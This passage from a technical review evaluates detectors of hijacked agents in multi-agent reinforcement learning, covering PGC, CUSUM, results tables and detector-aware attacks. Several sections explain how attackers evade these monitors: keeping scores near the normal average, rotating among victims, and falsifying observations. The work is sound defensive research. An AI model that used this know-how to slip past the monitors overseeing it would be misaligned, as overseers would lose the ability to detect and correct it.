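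which rises in a straight line as the score falls. Adding up these ratios is the same as running $S^-$ with a certain slack and a rescaled threshold. For $d = 4$, a slack of 0.5 corresponds to $c \approx 1.9$, a teammate whose errors have almost twice the normal variance. $S^-$ would then grow by 0.77 per step on average and reach the threshold of 10 after about 13 steps.

The same conversion gives a rough false alarm rate. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025), a review of the statistician Tze Leung Lai's work, gives the standard result that with a threshold of $\ln\gamma$ on the classical sum, false alarms are on average at least $\gamma$ normal steps apart. A threshold of 10 on $S^-$ equals about 6.7 on the classical scale, so a normal robot would trigger a false alarm on average at most once in about 800 steps, if all the assumptions held.

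Most real attacks would push a teammate toward particular actions, such as dropping the package, so its errors would have a direction and not just a wider scatter. PGC adds up the wrong quantity for such attacks. *Quickest Change Detection Using Mismatched CUSUM* (Cooper and Meyn, 2024) studies sums of this kind, assuming that the sum falls on average before the change and rises on average after it. PGC meets the first condition because of its slack, but meets the second only when the attack moves the average score by more than the slack.

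Cooper and Meyn also calculated the price of the mismatch. If false alarms are expensive and changes rare, the lowest achievable cost, which combines late and premature alarms, is roughly

$$\frac{\ln \kappa}{K - \Delta}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the weight on premature alarms, $K$ measures how much evidence for the change each step provides, and $\Delta$ is the part of that evidence the sum wastes, which is zero when the sum adds up log-likelihood ratios. Wasting half the evidence would double the cost.

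The scores are also dependent, whereas the classical guarantee assumes independence. The mean and variance are calculated for one step at a time, so they don't show how neighbouring scores relate. The scores would be independent if every prediction were exactly right and the observer's history always revealed the teammate's past actions. In practice, prediction errors persist. If a robot feels its load slipping and an observer cannot, the robot will act unexpectedly for several steps in a row, and low scores will tend to follow one another. If neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.5 that halves with each further step of separation, the sum of many scores has about three times the variance it would have if they were independent. False alarms then become more frequent than the estimated one in 800 steps.

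Lai extended the theory to dependent data in 1998. Tartakovsky and colleagues explain that CUSUM stays close to optimal as false alarms become very rare, if the defender knows the distribution of each observation given all earlier ones, both before and after the change. The average evidence per step must also converge to a constant. They add that defenders often know the distribution before the change but rarely the one after it. Lai handled this by averaging over a family of possible distributions after the change and looking back only a limited number of steps. An observer could do something similar with a family of likely attacks, but this would take more computation than keeping two running sums.

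### Does one bell curve fit?

The constant mean and variance depend on the assumption that a teammate's action is Gaussian given the observer's history. Kazari and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that many reinforcement learning algorithms for continuous actions use Gaussian policies. But such a policy is Gaussian given what the teammate has seen, which the observer does not know. In their appendix, they argue that the assumption still holds if the teammate's observation is also Gaussian given the observer's history and the policy's mean is a linear function of that observation. A neural network is not linear, although it may be nearly linear over a small range of inputs.

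The justification is weaker in Simple Tag and World Comm, two of the four environments, where the teams learned with a version of DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient). These policies give a single action for each observation, so if the agents act without added noise, all the spread in the observer's prediction comes from what the observer cannot see or has not learned.

Kazari and colleagues tested the assumption by averaging the normality score over episodes of normal play and comparing it with $-d/2$:

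| Environment | Action dimensions | Expected average | Measured average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | 4 | −2 | −2.010 |
| Simple Tag | 5 | −2.5 | −2.490 |
| World Comm | 9 | −4.5 | −4.441 |
| Pistonball | 1 | −0.5 | −0.508 |

The match is close. The largest gap, 0.03 standard deviations in World Comm, is far below the slack of 0.5, so it would not build up in the running sums.

This is good evidence that the predicted spreads have the right size, but weak evidence that the actions are Gaussian. The mean score is $-d/2$ for a distribution of any shape, as long as the predicted mean and covariance are correct. Maximum likelihood training also pushes the average toward $-d/2$, because if the squared distances averaged more than $d$, the network could improve its fit by widening all its bell curves by the same factor. The variance $d/2$ does depend on the Gaussian shape, so comparing the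 measured variance with it would have been a stronger test. An average over whole episodes can also hide changes within them. Scores that averaged −1 in the first half and −3 in the second would still average −2, but $S^-$ would climb throughout the second half.

The check can mislead when a teammate has two typical actions. Suppose a drone passes an obstacle on the left (−1) or right (+1) equally often, and the observer cannot tell which it will choose. The best single bell curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Every normal move is then one standard deviation from the mean and scores −0.5, so the measured average matches the expected one exactly. But flying straight into the obstacle, which a normal drone never does, would score 0, the most normal score possible. Only $S^+$ could detect this. With the slack of 0.05 from Pistonball and a threshold of 10, it would raise an alarm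 at the sixteenth step, probably long after the crash.

Kazari and colleagues acknowledge that a single Gaussian may fit such a teammate's actions badly, so they suggest a central observer for these environments.

A central observer that knew which way the drone was going would do better, but it may not be necessary here. The observer can already tell from normal play that the drone will go left or right, not straight ahead. A predictor that outputs a mixture of two Gaussians could express this and would give the straight path a very low score. However, the average score would again vary between situations, and the defender would lose the one alarm rule that a single Gaussian makes possible.

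PGC also needs at least one observer with access to each agent's actions, which is harder to arrange when actions are continuous than when they are chosen from a list. An observer may have to infer a teammate's motor forces from its movement, and wind or sensor noise will distort the estimate. If the distortion in each dimension has the same variance as the predicted spread, the average squared distance doubles, and a normal robot with four action dimensions averages a score of −4 instead of −2. With a slack of 0.5 and a threshold of 10, the robot would typically set off an alarm within about eleven steps. Training the predictors on inferred actions instead of the simulator's exact records would teach the network a wider spread, which would prevent these false alarms but also make small attacks harder to detect.

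## How well the continuous-action detector worked

Kazari and colleagues tested PGC in four games from PettingZoo, a collection of multi-agent test environments. In each game they trained a team, predictors on its normal play, and an attacker, then measured how well the observers' alarms separated attacked episodes from normal ones. PGC detected the most damaging attacker almost every time. It did much worse against some simpler attackers, a few of which still considerably reduced the team's reward.

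### Four environments and three attackers

| Environment | Team | Observers of each agent | Longest episode | Training algorithm | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | 5 robots | 1 or 2 | 200 steps | PPO | 0.5 |
| Tag | 3 predators | 2 | 25 steps | APE-X DDPG | 0.75 |
| World Comm | 4 chasers | 3 | 25 steps | APE-X DDPG | 0.5 |
| Pistonball | 10 pistons | 1 or 2 | 125 steps | PPO | 0.05 |

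PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts a policy in small steps. For continuous actions, the policy is usually a Gaussian. APE-X DDPG is the version of DDPG mentioned earlier.

In Multiwalker, the robots earn reward for moving their package to the right. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation page, *Multiwalker*, the penalty is 100 points when the package falls and, by default, also when any robot falls. An optimal policy scores about 300 points on a short course, according to the same page. The trained team averaged −12.7 points without an attack, so it probably failed in a fair number of normal episodes too.

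Tag is the predator-prey game from the 2023 tests, but each predator now sets five numbers instead of picking one of five moves. In World Comm the chasers earn reward for getting close to a green agent, which follows a fixed rule and can hide in forests. Their leader can always see everyone. It sets five numbers for its movement and four for a message to its team, according to Farama Foundation's *Simple World Comm*. The victim was probably the leader, since Kazari and colleagues list an expected normal score of −4.5 for this game, which corresponds to an agent with nine action dimensions.

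In Pistonball, each piston sees an image of its surroundings. The Farama Foundation describes a reward that combines the ball's total leftward movement with the movement each piston contributed.

The observers had better information than these games would give them. A Multiwalker robot observes only a neighbour's relative position, given as two slightly noisy numbers. It could not work out the forces on the neighbour's four joints from these, so the detector must have received the exact actions from the simulator.

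The three attackers that ignored the detector were:

- ACT, the direct-action attack, whose hostile policy trained for 20,000 episodes.
- RAND, which picks each action at random from the whole range.
- GRAD, which takes the victim's normal action and moves every component a fixed distance $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers its estimated value:

$$a^{adv} = \mathrm{Proj}\{a - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_a Q(\tau, a))\}$$

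Here $Q$ is the victim's estimate of future reward, and Proj moves the result back into the permitted range if necessary. PPO does not learn $Q$, so the attacker would have needed to estimate it separately in Multiwalker and Pistonball. Kazari and colleagues do not report $\epsilon$. They also trained attackers to evade the detector.

They ran 500 episodes for each attack and 500 without an attack, and counted an attack as detected when any agent other than the victim raised an alarm. For comparison, they ran the 2023 detector on the same tasks, dividing each action dimension into three intervals.

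### Detection and damage

The table gives the team's average reward and the AUC of both detectors. The damage column shows how much each attack reduced the team's reward, as a share of the reduction ACT caused.

| Environment and attack | Team reward | Damage relative to ACT | AUC, PGC | AUC, discretised 2023 detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker, no attack | −12.7 | | | |
| Multiwalker, ACT | −107.6 | 100% | 0.996 | 0.972 |
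| Multiwalker, RAND | −75.6 | 66% | 0.995 | 0.855 |
| Multiwalker, GRAD | −42.7 | 32% | 0.674 | 0.566 |
| Tag, no attack | 101.8 | | | |
| Tag, ACT | 64.9 | 100% | 0.993 | 0.948 |
| Tag, RAND | 68.1 | 91% | 0.843 | 0.893 |
| Tag, GRAD | 90.4 | 31% | 0.653 | 0.858 |
| World Comm, no attack | 37.6 | | | |
| World Comm, ACT | 26.7 | 100% | 0.995 | 0.821 |
| World Comm, RAND | 30.4 | 66% | 0.677 | 0.713 |
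| World Comm, GRAD | 34.7 | 27% | 0.884 | 0.913 |
| Pistonball, no attack | 228.6 | | | |
| Pistonball, ACT | 83.1 | 100% | 0.999 | 0.758 |
| Pistonball, RAND | 202.1 | 18% | 0.997 | 0.970 |
| Pistonball, GRAD | 215.1 | 9% | 0.581 | 0.554 |

Against ACT, PGC scored between 0.993 and 0.999 and the discretised detector between 0.758 and 0.972. The discretised detector did worst in Pistonball, where it divided each piston's action into three intervals, probably too few to separate a hostile movement from a normal one. A piston's action is a single number, so even a hundred intervals would have taken little computation. Kazari and colleagues also tried a version of PGC that averages scores over a window, as the 2023 detector does, and it still reached 0.99 against ACT in Pistonball. The improvement there must therefore have come mostly from the finer prediction, and a discretised detector with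 more intervals might have matched it.

In World Comm, the discretised detector could not use more intervals, because its predictor already needed almost 20,000 outputs with three. Kazari and colleagues note that a network with so many outputs needs much larger hidden layers to train well.

PGC had the higher AUC in eight of the twelve comparisons. The discretised detector did better in the other four, which were against RAND and GRAD in Tag and World Comm. The difference between 0.677 and 0.713 in World Comm may be chance, because an AUC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.017 with 500 attacked and 500 normal episodes. But the gap between 0.653 and 0.858 against GRAD in Tag is far too large to be chance.

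Kazari and colleagues attribute the GRAD results to the borders between intervals. A small change to an action hardly affects the PGC score, but it can push the action across a border into an interval that the teammate rarely uses. This explanation is plausible for GRAD, but it does not explain why the discretised detector also did better against random actions in Tag.

Tag and World Comm are also the two games in which the teams' policies were not Gaussian. If a predator in Tag usually pushed either fully or not at all, a predictor with three intervals could give the middle one a very low probability, while a single bell curve would treat a partial push as typical. Kazari and colleagues did not publish the distributions of the teams' actions, which would show whether this happened.

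### Damaging attacks that PGC often missed

Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with very limited impact on the team can escape detection. GRAD in Pistonball supports this conclusion, since it lowered the team's reward by 6% and the detector's AUC against it was 0.581. They also cite RAND in World Comm, calling the loss of reward "negligible". But that attack lowered the reward from 37.6 to 30.4, or 19%, while ACT, the strongest attack on this team, lowered it by 29%.

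Tag is a clearer exception. Random actions reduced the predators' reward by a third, 91% as much as the trained attacker did, but PGC's AUC was only 0.843. An AUC can be converted to a detection rate by assuming that the highest value a running sum reaches in an episode follows a bell curve, with the same width for attacked and normal episodes. With a threshold that gives false alarms in 1% of normal episodes, a detector with an AUC of 0.843 would then catch about 18% of attacks, compared with about 5% for an AUC of 0.677, as in World Comm, and about 88% for an AUC of 0.993.

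These misses matter because random actions are the easiest attack to carry out. The attacker needs no training and no knowledge of the team, and a broken controller could produce much the same behaviour.

The damage random actions cause does not predict how easily PGC detects them. In Pistonball they did little harm, yet the AUC was 0.997. Detection depends more on how precisely the observers can predict the victim. Suppose the victim's actions range from −1 to 1, so that random actions have a variance of 1/3. If the predictor expects an action near 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the squared distance of a random action averages $(1/3)/0.1^2 \approx 33$, compared with 1 for a normal teammate, and the alarm goes off almost at once. If the standard deviation is 0.58 instead, the average is $(1/3)/0.58^2 \approx 1$, the same as for a normal teammate.

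GRAD escapes for a different reason. It shifts each action by a small amount, and if this shift has length $\delta$, measured in the predictor's own standard deviations, the average squared distance rises from $d$ to $d + \delta^2$. The running sum for abnormally low scores then grows on average only if

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2\sqrt{d/2}} > k,$$

where $k$ is the slack. With the slack values in these tests, the shift would have to exceed about 1.2 standard deviations in Multiwalker and 1.5 in Tag and World Comm. In Pistonball 0.3 is enough in principle, but the sum then grows so slowly that ordinary fluctuations over 125 steps can hide it.

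In Multiwalker, GRAD lowered the team's reward by 30 points, about a third as much as ACT did, and PGC detected it with an AUC of 0.674. This also counts against the idea that only unimportant attacks escape detection. The results do support the abstract's narrower claim that PGC's AUC exceeds 0.95 against the most damaging attack in every environment.

### Which parts of the detector mattered

Kazari and colleagues changed one part of the detector at a time. Most of these comparisons used random actions, which were hard enough to detect for differences to appear. The table shows AUC against RAND:

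| Version | Multiwalker | Tag | World Comm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGC | 0.995 | 0.843 | 0.677 |
| One shared predictor per watched agent | 0.995 | 0.817 | 0.713 |
| Window average instead of CUSUM | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Independent action dimensions | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Beta distribution | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Dirichlet distribution | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The version with independent dimensions predicts a variance for each action dimension and ignores how the dimensions vary together. It needs fewer outputs, 10 instead of 20 in Tag, but it could barely detect random actions there. In the earlier example of two forces with a correlation of 0.9, a random attacker might produce forces with the same spread but no correlation. A predictor that models the correlation gives the random actions an average squared distance of $2/(1-0.9^2) \approx 10.5$, against 2 for the normal teammate. A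 predictor that ignores it gives both 2. The near-chance results in Tag and World Comm suggest that the observers could predict little about any single dimension, and that most of the evidence was in how the dimensions varied together.

Beta and Dirichlet distributions did no better than chance in these tests, although their fixed range seems to suit actions with a minimum and a maximum. One possible reason is that the normality score divides by the highest density. A Beta density can rise without limit towards the ends of its range, as it does for a teammate that usually acts at the extremes, and then it has no highest value.

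The comparison also puts these distributions at a disadvantage. Their average score varies with the situation, so Kazari and colleagues could not use CUSUM and used the window average instead. The fair comparison is with the Gaussian version that also used a window average, which scored 0.68, 0.80 and 0.55. The Gaussian still did clearly better in Multiwalker and Tag, but all three were close to chance in World Comm.

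Replacing CUSUM with the window average made little difference against ACT, where the AUC stayed at 0.97 or higher in every environment. Against random actions, the AUC fell sharply in Multiwalker and from 0.997 to 0.83 in Pistonball. A window average can miss a moderate, lasting shift because it is noisy at the start of an episode, when it covers only a few steps. For example, random actions might lower a Multiwalker robot's average score from −2 to −3. If the average covers the whole episode so far, as in the main 2023 tests, a normal robot falls below −3 on its first step about 20% of the time. The defender then has to set the threshold well below −3, and the attack never reaches it. CUSUM's running sum, with a slack of 0.5, would grow by 0.21 per step and pass a threshold of 10 after about 48 steps.

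The choice of slack was important in Multiwalker and less so elsewhere:

- Against ACT in Multiwalker, the AUC was 0.79 without slack, 0.99 with a slack of 0.5 and 0.98 with a slack of 1.
- Against random actions in Multiwalker, it was 0.85, 0.99 and 0.55 for the same values.
- Against ACT in the other three games, it stayed between 0.96 and 0.99 for every value tested.

Without slack, the sums don't tend to fall back down. If a normal robot's scores were independent, one of these sums would typically reach about 18 during a 200-step episode, and an attacked episode that ends early because a robot falls has less time to exceed that level. Too much slack completely cancels a moderate shift in the average score. The drop to 0.55 suggests that random actions shifted the average by between 0.5 and 1 standard deviations.

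The best slack therefore depends on the attack, which a defender does not know in advance. Kazari and colleagues used a different slack value in almost every environment and do not explain how they chose the values. If they chose them after seeing results against the test attacks, the reported AUCs are somewhat too high.

### Shared predictors and two victims

Sharing one predictor among all the observers of an agent barely changed the results. The AUC against ACT stayed between 0.994 and 0.999 in all four games. Sharing reduces the number of networks from 12 to 4 for the World Comm team and from 18 to 10 in Pistonball, where each piston watches only its neighbours. The AUC against random actions rose from 0.677 to 0.713 in World Comm and fell from 0.843 to 0.817 in Tag. Kazari and colleagues suggest that a shared network may learn better because it sees more examples, but both changes are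 small enough to be chance.

They also attacked two agents at once in Multiwalker and Pistonball, and counted a detection only when the observers had identified both victims:

| Environment and attack | Reward, one victim | AUC, one victim | Reward, two victims | AUC, two victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker, ACT | −107.6 | 0.996 | −109.6 | 0.998 |
| Multiwalker, RAND | −75.6 | 0.995 | −96.0 | 0.997 |
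| Pistonball, ACT | 83.1 | 0.999 | 75.8 | 0.997 |
| Pistonball, RAND | 202.1 | 0.997 | 180.6 | 0.983 |

A second victim hardly made ACT more harmful. In Multiwalker, one hostile robot already brought the reward close to the penalty for a fall, so a second could lower it only slightly further. The detection results are good but not strictly comparable with those for one victim. If a normal episode counts as a false alarm only when observers flag both of the chosen agents, false alarms become rarer, which may be why the AUC rose slightly in Multiwalker.

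Kazari and colleagues expected this result because each predictor learns one agent's normal behaviour, and an agent's score does not depend on what the others do. But an attack on one agent can make its teammates behave in unfamiliar ways. Like the 2023 tests, these do not show how often observers would wrongly flag an uncompromised agent.

The arrangement of observers could also fail with two compromised pistons. Only neighbouring pistons observe each other, so if an attacker controlled the last two in the row, the end piston's only observer would be compromised.

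### Watching one's own observations

An agent might also notice an attack without predicting anyone's actions, because a compromised teammate changes what everyone else sees. Kazari and colleagues tested this with a method that Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed for a single agent. The original method works as follows:

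1. It runs the agent through normal play and records the output of the last hidden layer of its policy network for each observation, a list of numbers called features.
2. It compresses the features with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which they vary most.
3. For each possible action $c$, it fits a Gaussian with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ to the features of the observations that led to that action.
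4. It measures how far the features $f(s)$ of a new observation lie from the nearest Gaussian, and raises an alarm if the distance is too large:

$$M(s) = \min_c\,(f(s)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1} (f(s)-\mu_c)$$

Zhang and colleagues built it to find bad inputs and tested it on Atari games with random noise, deliberately falsified images and images from a different game. *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) added tests on simple control tasks and driving scenarios.

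Kazari and colleagues had each agent track its own observations in this way, with 30 compressed features and three intervals per action dimension. Against ACT, the AUC was 0.61 in Multiwalker and 0.55 in Tag. Against RAND and GRAD, it was 0.50 in both games, no better than guessing. Even a successful alarm would show only that something was wrong, not which agent was the victim.

The poor result is unsurprising. An uncompromised robot's observations are still genuine when its teammate is attacked, and they may look much like its observations in an ordinary bad moment, such as when a package starts to slip. The division into intervals also produces 81 Gaussians in Multiwalker and 243 in Tag, and an observation raises an alarm only if it is far from all of them.

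But the test does not separate the effect of watching actions from the effect of accumulating evidence, because the observation method judges each step by itself while PGC adds up small deviations over many steps. Running a CUSUM on the observation distances would have been a closer comparison, although it still would not identify which teammate was compromised.

### Why the detection times are not comparable with those of 2023

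PGC detected ACT within five steps on average in all four games at a very low false positive rate, and almost immediately in Multiwalker. In the 2023 StarCraft experiments, detection took up to ten steps on the MMM map. PGC is not necessarily faster, because Kazari and colleagues measured detection time differently in the two studies. In 2025 they averaged only over attacks that the detector caught, while in 2023 they counted a missed attack as lasting until the end of the episode.

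The 2025 measure can improve when a detector gets worse. Suppose the alarm goes off at step 2 in five attacked episodes and at step 20 in five others, an average of 11 steps, and each episode lasts 25 steps. A stricter threshold might delay the five early alarms to step 3 and prevent the five late ones. The 2025 measure would fall to 3 steps, while the 2023 measure would rise to 14.

For ACT, the two definitions should give similar results, since PGC missed few of these attacks. Against random actions in Tag or World Comm, the detection time could be short even if PGC missed many attacks. The games also differ. A robot that applies the wrong force to its legs is detected sooner than a Marine that retreats a little early.

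The 2023 paper reports tests with attacks that begin partway through an episode, but the 2025 paper does not, even though a running sum should have its clearest advantage over a long average against such attacks.

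## Attackers that try to go unnoticed (2023–2025)

The ACT and OBS attackers ignore the detector, so a high AUC against them is weak evidence that the detector would catch an attacker who knows that teammates are watching. Kazari and colleagues therefore also tested their 2023 detector against DYN, a detector-aware attack that balances harm to the team against the risk of raising an alarm. They reasoned that a detector that works against a fully informed attacker should also work against attackers who know less.

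According to Dán's (2025) lecture slides, *From Pixels to Policies*, the attack assumes access to the observers' predictors and thresholds. The attacker would also need the observers' histories to calculate the scores exactly, because each prediction depends on what the observer has seen. Few real attackers would have all of this information.

### Undetectable on average

Kazari and colleagues call an attack on victim $v$ "expectedly undetectable" if the expected window average of the victim's scores never falls below any observer's threshold:

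$$E\big[c_t^{iv}\big] \ge \beta^{iv} \quad \text{for every step } t \text{ and every observer } i \ne v.$$

The expectation is an average over many episodes. The worst attack of this kind is the one that costs the team the most reward while meeting the condition. Finding it is intractable, because each window average depends on a whole series of past scores. Kazari and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with a looser one that concerns only the discounted sum of the scores:

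$$E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} z_t^{iv}\Big] \ge \frac{\beta^{iv}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The right-hand side is the value the sum would have if every score equalled the threshold. Any attack that meets the original condition also meets this one, and the proof takes two steps:

1. Let $S_T$ be the expected average score over the first $T$ steps. These steps can be cut into consecutive windows, with a shorter one at the start. If no window average is expected to fall below $\beta$, then $S_T$ cannot fall below $\beta$ either.
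2. The discounted sum, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, is a weighted average of all the $S_T$:

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}E[z_t] = \sum_{T=1}^{\infty}(1-\gamma)^2\,\gamma^{T-1}\,T\,S_T.$$

The weights on the right add up to 1, so the result is also at least $\beta$.

The looser condition admits more attacks, so the worst attack under it does at least as much harm as the worst expectedly undetectable one. Solving the relaxed problem would therefore give a defender an upper limit on the harm from any expectedly undetectable attack.

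### What the bound leaves open

The definition concerns averages over many episodes, but detectors raise alarms in individual episodes. Suppose the threshold is −1 and an attack keeps the expected average at −0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between episodes. The attack is expectedly undetectable, yet at any given step an episode's average is below the threshold about 37% of the time.

The opposite case is worse for the defender. Suppose an attack harms the team in every episode, and the victim's average is −0.5 in eight episodes out of ten and −4 in the other two. The expected average is −1.2, so the attack is not expectedly undetectable and the bound does not cover it, but the detector would still miss it in 80% of episodes.

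The relaxed condition can also be very loose in short games. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a threshold of −1, the discounted sum may fall as low as −100. In a 25-step episode, as in Simple Tag, the discount weights add up to only 22.2, so an attack could meet the condition while averaging −4.5 per step, which would set off the real alarm almost at once. The bound would still be valid, but it might be no lower than the harm an unrestricted attacker can do. In a 150-step episode, the permitted average is about −1.3, much closer to the threshold.

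The bound also requires the best solution of the relaxed problem, which an attacker found by learning may not reach. Such an attacker could do more or less harm than the worst expectedly undetectable attack, so the harm it does is not an upper limit. Kazari and colleagues cite a proof that their procedure converges if the learning algorithm finds a good enough policy at each stage, but this condition is hard to check for a neural network. In their tests they compared attackers with different degrees of caution and did not report a value for the bound.

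The bound is also specific to one score. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) earlier studied the same trade-off for a single agent, measuring stealth by how much information each step gives to any detector.

### StarCraft, Tag and the foraging exception

A weight $\lambda$ sets how cautious a DYN attacker is. When $\lambda$ is zero, the attacker ignores the detector and is identical to ACT. Kazari and colleagues plotted the team's remaining success against the share of attacks detected, at a fixed false positive rate. They measured success by win rate in StarCraft and by total reward in the other games, then rescaled it so that a team without an attack scored 1 and a team under ACT scored 0.

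On both StarCraft maps and in Simple Tag, harder-to-detect attackers did less harm. To avoid an alarm, the attacker had to keep the victim close to its normal behaviour, and a victim that behaves almost normally is still useful to its team. On MMM, mild caution did little to help the attacker avoid detection. The detector caught it within 10 steps on average with almost no false alarms, much as it caught ACT and OBS.

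A more cautious attacker on the same map barely lowered the victim's score when it took over. The detector caught this attacker sooner when the attack began partway through the episode than when it began at the first step, the opposite of the result for ACT. Kazari and colleagues explain that a victim's average score is highest at the start of an episode, so it is already closer to the threshold when an attack starts later.

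Level-Based Foraging was the exception. One DYN attacker did as much harm there as ACT, but the detector caught it only about 20% of the time. The detector's AUC against ACT in this game was 0.979.

Kazari and colleagues suggest two reasons. The agents' observations may have too little in common for one agent to judge another, as in the earlier private-signal example. Or the task may need such exact coordination that a small change in the victim's behaviour causes a large loss.

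The rules of the game make the second reason plausible. Suppose two agents must pick up an item together, and the observer's predictor gives the victim a probability of 0.6 of picking it up now and 0.3 of waiting. Waiting scores $\ln(0.3/0.6) \approx -0.69$, which is not unusual, but if the victim waits at the wrong moment, the team does not get the item, whereas a single missed shot in StarCraft rarely decides a battle.

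Giving the observer the victim's observations could help separate the two explanations. If the observer then caught the attacker much more often, the main problem would be that teammates cannot see what the victim sees. If detection stayed poor, the likelier cause would be the victim's own policy, which in this game assigns a probability to each action. An attacker can then choose the least helpful of several actions the victim might have taken anyway, and even a perfect prediction of those probabilities would not make that choice look strange.

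### Attackers that knew about PGC

In 2025 Kazari and colleagues tested PGC against two DYN attackers in each game. These attackers aimed to harm the team while keeping the victim's score close to its normal average of $-d/2$. DYN2 put more weight on keeping the score normal than DYN1 did. The table shows each attacker's damage as a share of ACT's, and the AUC of three detectors: PGC, PGC with a window average instead of the running sums, and the discretised 2023 detector.

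| Environment and attack | Team reward | Damage relative to ACT | AUC, PGC | AUC, window average | AUC, discretised 2023 detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker, DYN1 | −96.9 | 89% | 0.929 | 0.96 | 0.818 |
| Multiwalker, DYN2 | −89.6 | 81% | 0.954 | 0.89 | 0.788 |
| Tag, DYN1 | 65.1 | 99% | 0.988 | 0.97 | 0.964 |
| Tag, DYN2 | 69.2 | 88% | 0.968 | 0.95 | 0.944 |
| World Comm, DYN1 | 27.8 | 90% | 0.992 | 0.97 | 0.754 |
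| World Comm, DYN2 | 30.1 | 69% | 0.912 | 0.97 | 0.707 |
| Pistonball, DYN1 | 95.5 | 91% | 0.907 | 0.90 | 0.711 |
| Pistonball, DYN2 | 139.3 | 61% | 0.876 | 0.81 | 0.658 |

PGC's AUC ranged from 0.876 to 0.992, and it beat the discretised detector in all eight cases, even though the attackers had learned to evade only PGC. The running sums did better than the window average in six cases. The slack made more difference than it had against ACT. In Multiwalker, PGC's AUC against DYN1 was 0.58 without slack and 0.92 with a slack of 0.5.

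These results cast doubt on the conclusion that only low-impact attacks can escape detection. In Pistonball, DYN1 cut the team's reward by more than half, from 228.6 to 95.5, which was 91% of the damage ACT did. PGC's AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.907. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a detector with an AUC of 0.907 catches about a third of attacks when it raises false alarms in 1% of normal episodes, though the real share could be higher or lower.

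More caution did not always help the attacker. In Multiwalker, DYN2 did less damage than DYN1 and was easier to detect. Each attacker was trained separately, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

There is also direct evidence that these attackers were not the worst case. In both World Comm and Tag, random actions did about as much damage as DYN2 without requiring any knowledge of the detector, yet PGC detected the random actions much less reliably.

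One possible reason is that the DYN attackers tried to keep every score near the normal average, which is stricter than avoiding an alarm requires. With four action dimensions, a normal agent's score differs from its average by about 1.1 on a typical step, and the running sums tolerate this because deviations in opposite directions cancel out. An attacker that allowed such fluctuations would have had more freedom to do harm. The AUCs in the table therefore measure PGC's performance against two particular attackers per game and probably overestimate its worst-case performance.

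### An independent test in eight tasks

In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the 2023 detector, which they had not designed, to measure how stealthy their new attack was. The attacker cannot see inside the agents' networks or control their actions. It falsifies the observations of one agent at a time and can pick a different agent at every step. The attack was not designed to evade the normality score.

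The tests covered four StarCraft maps, two football scenarios and two particle tasks. The table compares the new attack with Lin and colleagues' 2020 observation attack, which always targets the same agent. A lower F1 means the detector did worse.

| Task | Win rate without attack | Win rate, 2020 attack | F1, 2020 attack | Win rate, new attack | F1, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 1c3s5z | 100% | 25% | 0.66 | 0% | 0.57 |
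| StarCraft, 8m | 100% | 32% | 0.69 | 0% | 0.59 |
| StarCraft, bane_vs_bane | 100% | 43% | 0.61 | 22% | 0.39 |
| StarCraft, 27m_vs_30m | 94% | 47% | 0.62 | 28% | 0.36 |
| Football, counterattack | 100% | 6% | 0.71 | 0% | 0.61 |
| Football, three against one | 100% | 21% | 0.74 | 0% | 0.67 |

The particle tasks have no winner, so Chen and colleagues measured reward there. The new attack lowered reward from −547 to −1,059 in one task and from −9.7 to −38.8 in the other. Detection F1 was 0.63 and 0.71, compared with 0.74 and 0.79 for the 2020 attack.

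In all eight tasks, the new attack did more harm than the older one and was harder to detect. In Kazari and colleagues' work, by contrast, more harmful attacks were mostly easier to detect. On 27m_vs_30m, where 27 Marines fight 30, the new attack cut the team's win rate from 94% to 28%, and the detector's F1 score was 0.36. Training the team to withstand attacks hardly helped, since its win rate on the same map still fell from 84% to 29%.

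Chen and colleagues do not give a threshold or false positive rate, or say whether they counted agents, time steps or episodes, so it is unclear how much this result counts against the detector. An F1 of 0.36 could mean that the detector catches 22% of attacks with no false alarms, which would make the attack stealthy, or that it catches every attack but 78% of its alarms are false, which would not.

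How good these F1 scores are also depends on the share of data that was under attack. If half of the episodes were attacked, a detector that always raised an alarm would reach an F1 of 0.67, higher than the actual detector scored against the new attack in six of the eight tasks. But if Chen and colleagues counted agents at each step, with one of 27 under attack, the constant alarm would reach only 0.07, and 0.36 would be respectable.

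For the same reasons, these F1 scores cannot be compared with the AUCs of Kazari and colleagues, which reached 0.999 for the 2020 attack on two other StarCraft maps. The two measures can also rank results in opposite orders. In Murimi's tests on 25 traffic lights, the detector with the higher AUC (0.917 against 0.843) had the lower F1 (0.480 against 0.500), although the two detectors faced different attacks.

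Chen and colleagues may also have used a somewhat different detector, which they describe as predicting all agents' actions from the state, whereas the 2023 detector uses each observer's local observations. A predictor with the full state should, if anything, do better, so this difference would not explain the low scores. The missing threshold might explain them, because a badly placed threshold can give a good detector a poor F1. Researchers presenting a new attack also have little reason to tune the detector carefully.

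The comparison between the two attacks is more reliable than the individual scores, since both were tested against the same detector. The scores probably differ because the 2023 detector keeps a separate average for each teammate, which works best when the victim stays the same. Suppose normal steps score −0.5 and attacked steps −3, and the attacker divides its attacks evenly among 27 agents. Each agent's average then falls only from −0.5 to about −0.59, which no sensible threshold would catch.

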